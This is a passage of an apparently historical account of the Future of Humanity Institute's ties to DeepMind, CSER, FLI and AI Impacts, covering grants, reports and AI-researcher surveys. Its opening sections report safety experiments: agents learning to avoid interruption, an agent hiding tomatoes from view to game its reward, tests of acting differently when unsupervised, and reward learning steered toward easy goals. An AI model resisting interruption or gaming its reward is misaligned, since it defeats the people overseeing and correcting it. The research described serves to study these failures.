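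Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy agent related to Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. Rainbow's success depended on a change to the implementation, which ensured that when an interruption replaced Rainbow's chosen move, it learned from the move it actually made. A2C adjusts its policy directly, so its failure suggests that at least some of the methods whose safety Orseau and Armstrong left open are unsafe without modification.

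Off-policy learning stops an agent from learning about interruptions, but it can also stop the agent from learning about its own lasting faults. In another of the worlds, an agent could drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky was worth 5 points but made the agent move at random most of the time. Rainbow drank it, because off-policy learning values each move as if the agent could follow the best policy afterward. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the whisky.

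Eight DeepMind researchers wrote "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of simple test environments for AI agents, with help from FHI and MIRI. They developed one environment from a suggestion by Toby Ord of FHI. The agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and can put a bucket over its head so that all of them look watered. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped with another environment, which tests whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. The acknowledgments also thank Bostrom, Drexler and Evans for feedback. These credits are good evidence that FHI influenced DeepMind's safety work, because they come from DeepMind's own researchers.

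These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the leading AI systems are language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the tests on four such models without telling them the aim or the rules. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum, while GPT-5-mini scored about −18. But Qwen had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. It entered the cell and, when interrupted, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Its score doesn't show whether it would accept an interruption it understood.

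Developers now also write acceptance of shutdown into the principles they want language models to follow. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models would require them to accept shutdown, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal reported on it in September 2026.

### Who could claim the paper?

*Safely Interruptible Agents* lists Armstrong under both FHI and MIRI. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced the paper as a collaboration between Oxford and DeepMind and left out MIRI. Pickles did the same in the university's notice, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*. MIRI introduced Armstrong as a MIRI research associate and left out FHI. FHI has the stronger claim, since he was a fellow there and only an associate at MIRI.

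The two institutes also promoted the paper differently. FHI emphasized practical uses, such as training a Mars rover on Earth, where staff can fetch it when it goes out of bounds. The rover must not learn to rely on this, because nobody will fetch it on Mars. MIRI was more interested in superintelligent systems and called interruptibility one part of corrigibility. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, called corrigibility "safe value change" and interruptibility "safe policy change". A corrigible agent lets people change its goals, while an interruptible agent lets them override its behavior. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper groundbreaking, though it solved little of the larger problem.

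### Later joint papers

When Orseau said in 2016 that there was "no doubt" FHI and DeepMind would work together again, he had already written a paper with Leike, Lattimore and Hutter on agents that choose randomly, like those in the grain of truth paper. It won Leike the best student paper award at the conference where Orseau and Armstrong presented theirs. FHI and DeepMind's later joint work includes "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online", which Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg published in 2020. It is about agents that learn what to value while they act, and may steer that learning toward goals that are easy to satisfy.

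The joint work on incentives took a more general approach. In "Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" (2021), Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Ryan Carey of FHI and three colleagues drew an agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the agent's decision through some variable to its reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. In one example, a system chooses posts to show people and earns reward for clicks. One path runs from the posts through the readers' political opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. Rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted from readers' original opinions removes the path. Designers can look for such incentives before training a system, if the diagram is correct.

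### From FHI to DeepMind

FHI hired Jan Leike in 2016, and he had moved to DeepMind by the time FHI published its review of that year. He remained an FHI research associate, and a photograph in Sandberg's report shows him at an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018. Allan Dafoe, who had built up FHI's work on AI governance, joined DeepMind in 2021 and went on to lead governance work there.

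Jan Leike spent four years at DeepMind, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan's 2023 interview with him. He worked there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to produce what people judge to be good. He joined OpenAI in early 2021 and helped develop ChatGPT, which relies heavily on that method. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, began leading a team that aimed to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. Leike told Filan that human feedback would not be enough for superintelligent systems, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

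Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, citing safety concerns, and joined its competitor Anthropic the same month (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*). An undated profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team (*Jan Leike*). Fortune (2026) identified Evan Hubinger as alignment science lead in September 2026, so Leike may no longer have held that post. FHI employed Leike for less than a year and can claim little credit for his work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

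## How did FHI work with CSER, the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts?

FHI set up one research centre with CSER and joined another that Cambridge led. It won the largest grant in FLI's first funding round, and Katja Grace worked with both FHI and AI Impacts. The best-known results were a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a series of surveys of AI researchers. The same people and funders were often involved in this work. Some of the sharpest criticism of the field came from people at FHI and CSER.

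### A sibling institute at Cambridge

Sandberg credits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator and then CSER's first executive director, with being "instrumental" in starting CSER in 2012. He was already one of the few people who knew how to run an institute devoted to existential risk, since hardly any existed besides FHI.

Sandberg describes FHI and CSER as "sibling institutes" that shared a core focus but developed differently. CSER took on a wide range of risks, including climate change and warfare, while FHI increasingly concentrated on AI and biotechnology.

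In 2016 they held their workshop on AI policy and another on biological engineering. The second aimed to identify the 15 to 20 developments likely to have the most impact. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, its participants included Eric Drexler and Piers Millett, a former acting head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. The following year, Bonnie Wintle of CSER and colleagues including Drexler and Millett published a list of 20 such developments in the journal *eLife*. Drexler also helped lead a CSER workshop on manufacturing with atomic precision, his specialty.

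### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It had 79 participants, and Tallinn paid for all of it. FHI took part but did not organize it. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the main results as an open letter that more than 8,600 people signed, a document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk. Musk said at the time that he gave the money because leading AI researchers had said safety was important. He had also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so FHI may have influenced him before the conference.

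FHI also took part in FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up principles for developing AI. Bostrom attended, as did Musk and the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Future of Life Institute*.

Musk's money mattered more to FHI than either meeting. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and Musk contributed most of the rest. The winners included FHI, CSER, MIRI and AI Impacts.

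| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, for FHI and CSER | A joint centre for AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, FHI | Learning people's values from their behavior | $227,212 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, FHI | Deciding which AI safety work to do first | $119,670 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Studying when and how advanced AI will arrive | $49,310 |

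These five grants come to about $2.1 million, nearly a third of the round. Programs that infer what people want from what they do are usually built on the assumption that people choose well, so they would treat a procrastinator's delay as a sign that the task didn't matter. Evans wanted to correct this weakness. Fallenstein's project included better models of corrigible agents, the subject of MIRI's paper with Armstrong.

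British announcements gave the joint centre's $1.5 million grant as £1 million, which matches the exchange rate Ó hÉigeartaigh used later that year when he equated £10 million with about $15 million. Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for FHI researchers is the sum of the grants to Bostrom, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, so it includes whatever part of the joint centre's money went to Cambridge. It also counts Cotton-Barratt as FHI, as the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) did, but FLI listed him under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford.

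FLI's own totals for the round also vary. It reported a total of $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on a later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, while the grants it listed individually add up to $6.7 million.

Tallinn had co-founded both FLI, which ran the competition, and CSER, which shared the largest grant. The next largest, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell of Berkeley, whom FLI counted among its own people. FLI used 16 reviewers, and in 2015 it would have been hard to find many experts on AI risk without ties to FLI. Still, the joint centre won more than four times as much as any other applicant and was the only winner in its category.

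### The two joint centres

Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the new Strategic AI Research Centre, which was to devise and test policies for governments and companies. In their proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, they argued that policy on powerful technologies such as nuclear fission had often come only after people were using them. They thought safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start before the technology existed.

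The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. FHI still had only about 24 people at the end of 2016, so the prediction is more a sign of how small the field was than of how large FHI was.

The second centre was much larger. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as the centre's leaders. It had branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Russell. About ten new postdocs would work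 across these sites. The centre would also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, which had not been the main focus of Bostrom's book or CSER's work on AI.

CSER has a stronger claim than FHI to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) traces the proposal to CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre, and the grant went to Cambridge. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said that the grant would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its own research, but FHI received only part of it. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre both outlasted FHI. In 2023 Cambridge brought them together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

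### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the Strategic AI Research Centre's best-known product, began as a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Miles Brundage, whom FHI had hired to work on policy for the centre, helped organize the workshop. The report came out a year later and combined the workshop's findings with further research.

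"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" lists its 26 authors in order of contribution. Miles Brundage of FHI came first, followed by Shahar Avin of CSER, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy. FHI and CSER therefore led the work, but most of the authors came from elsewhere. Seven gave FHI as an affiliation and four gave CSER. The other 15 included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the security company Endgame.

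Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years. They left out accidents and races between AI developers, both of which had long concerned FHI, so they did not have to agree with Bostrom about superintelligence.

One of their main examples was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person while posing as someone they trust. An attacker could send one crude email to a million people or spend hours researching a single victim and writing something convincing. AI that did the research and the writing would let attackers send a million convincing emails. Brundage and colleagues expected similar changes outside computer security, including drones that attack without a pilot and propaganda tailored to each reader.

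AI researchers usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues' most contentious suggestion was that researchers in sensitive areas should first assess how others might misuse the work, and perhaps give people controlled access to a system instead of releasing it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious use. Clark worked there and Brundage had joined by then, so the idea could easily have reached the company through them.

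### AI Impacts and the expert surveys

In the summer of 2015, AI Impacts was short of money. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, thanked FHI for $8,700 and FLI for a $49,310 grant, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. FLI listed her grant under MIRI. When she published her survey of AI researchers two years later, she listed FHI and AI Impacts as her affiliations.

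The survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had five authors from FHI, AI Impacts and Yale, including Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work, and FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy for supporting it.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. They mainly asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had used the same term in an FHI survey in 2012 and 2013, for a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition, under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They instead asked some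 respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

Each person gave three points, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points. They then averaged the curves and found the date at which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the latest results.

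| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance that machines are better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines are better at every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasts for tasks and occupations should be nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet they are about 70 years apart. The form of the question also mattered. In 2023, people who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the estimates of people who gave a probability for each of several years implied 34. The answers vary so much that the exact dates mean little, but the shift between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence because both rounds used almost the same wording.

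In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared the researchers who answered their survey with those who did not. They called the differences small, but respondents had far fewer citations on average, about 2,700 against 4,500, and less experience. This probably didn't distort the forecast dates much, since neither citations nor experience predicted a person's forecast. Where respondents had studied as undergraduates mattered more. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The response rate fell to 15% in 2023.

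The surveys are also the usual source for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 question didn't offer stopping as an answer, so the results are not directly comparable.

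Grace's 2024 paper no longer lists FHI as an affiliation. AI Impacts kept publishing after FHI closed, though not often. As of January 2026, its latest blog post was from October 2025, in which Grace answered questions about the survey's methods.

### The forecast about theorems

One 2016 question was when AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and choose the theorems itself. The 31 people who answered gave this a 50% chance of happening within 43 years, by around 2059. In 2023, researchers gave it a 50% chance within 22 years, by around 2045. They put the 50% date 27 years away for solving long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each.

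AI began solving long-standing problems much sooner. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026, "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?").

People had chosen this problem, so solving it doesn't fully meet the 2016 wording. But OpenAI also released hundreds of AI-generated results in October 2026. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, nearly all of them before that release. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

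A forecast that gives a 50% chance by 2059 still leaves some chance of a much earlier date, so a single surprise doesn't discredit the method. Researchers have also predicted advances too early. In 2016 they estimated that AI would take about six years to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant, and in 2023 they still expected this to happen within the next ten. Grace and colleagues had warned that expertise in AI does not make people good at forecasting it.

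### Was the network too close?

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published the best-known criticism from inside the field, "Democratising Risk", in December 2021. They argued that one outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the study of existential risk. They traced it to three beliefs: that people should use technology to transcend human limits, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that the distant future matters most. Few people hold all three, they argued, so researchers should separate the study of extinction from this ethics and give the public more say over which risks to take.

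In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, Cremer and Kemp said that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared that criticizing leading figures would cost them money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but thought it harmful either way. Some readers replied that the paper made too many claims with too little argument, which could also explain colleagues' objections.

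Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety from outside the field in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They described people in AI safety as a single community that draws on effective altruism and produces its own evidence through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members bring its assumptions with them when they move into companies, universities and government.

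In their report, Brundage and colleagues relied on Grace's 2017 survey for their one statement about when AI might surpass people at everything. Dafoe and Evans co-wrote both the report and the survey. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the survey and for the grant behind the joint centre, and one of its staff was the report's fourth author. Two of the report's authors from outside FHI and CSER, Heather Roff and Jacob Steinhardt, had won FLI grants in 2015.

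The survey is also the best evidence against the charge. People in the network wrote the questions, but the answers came from hundreds of researchers selected only by where they had published. Many of the answers were unwelcome. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought working on the risk from highly advanced AI was less valuable than other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Grace and colleagues published those figures with the rest.
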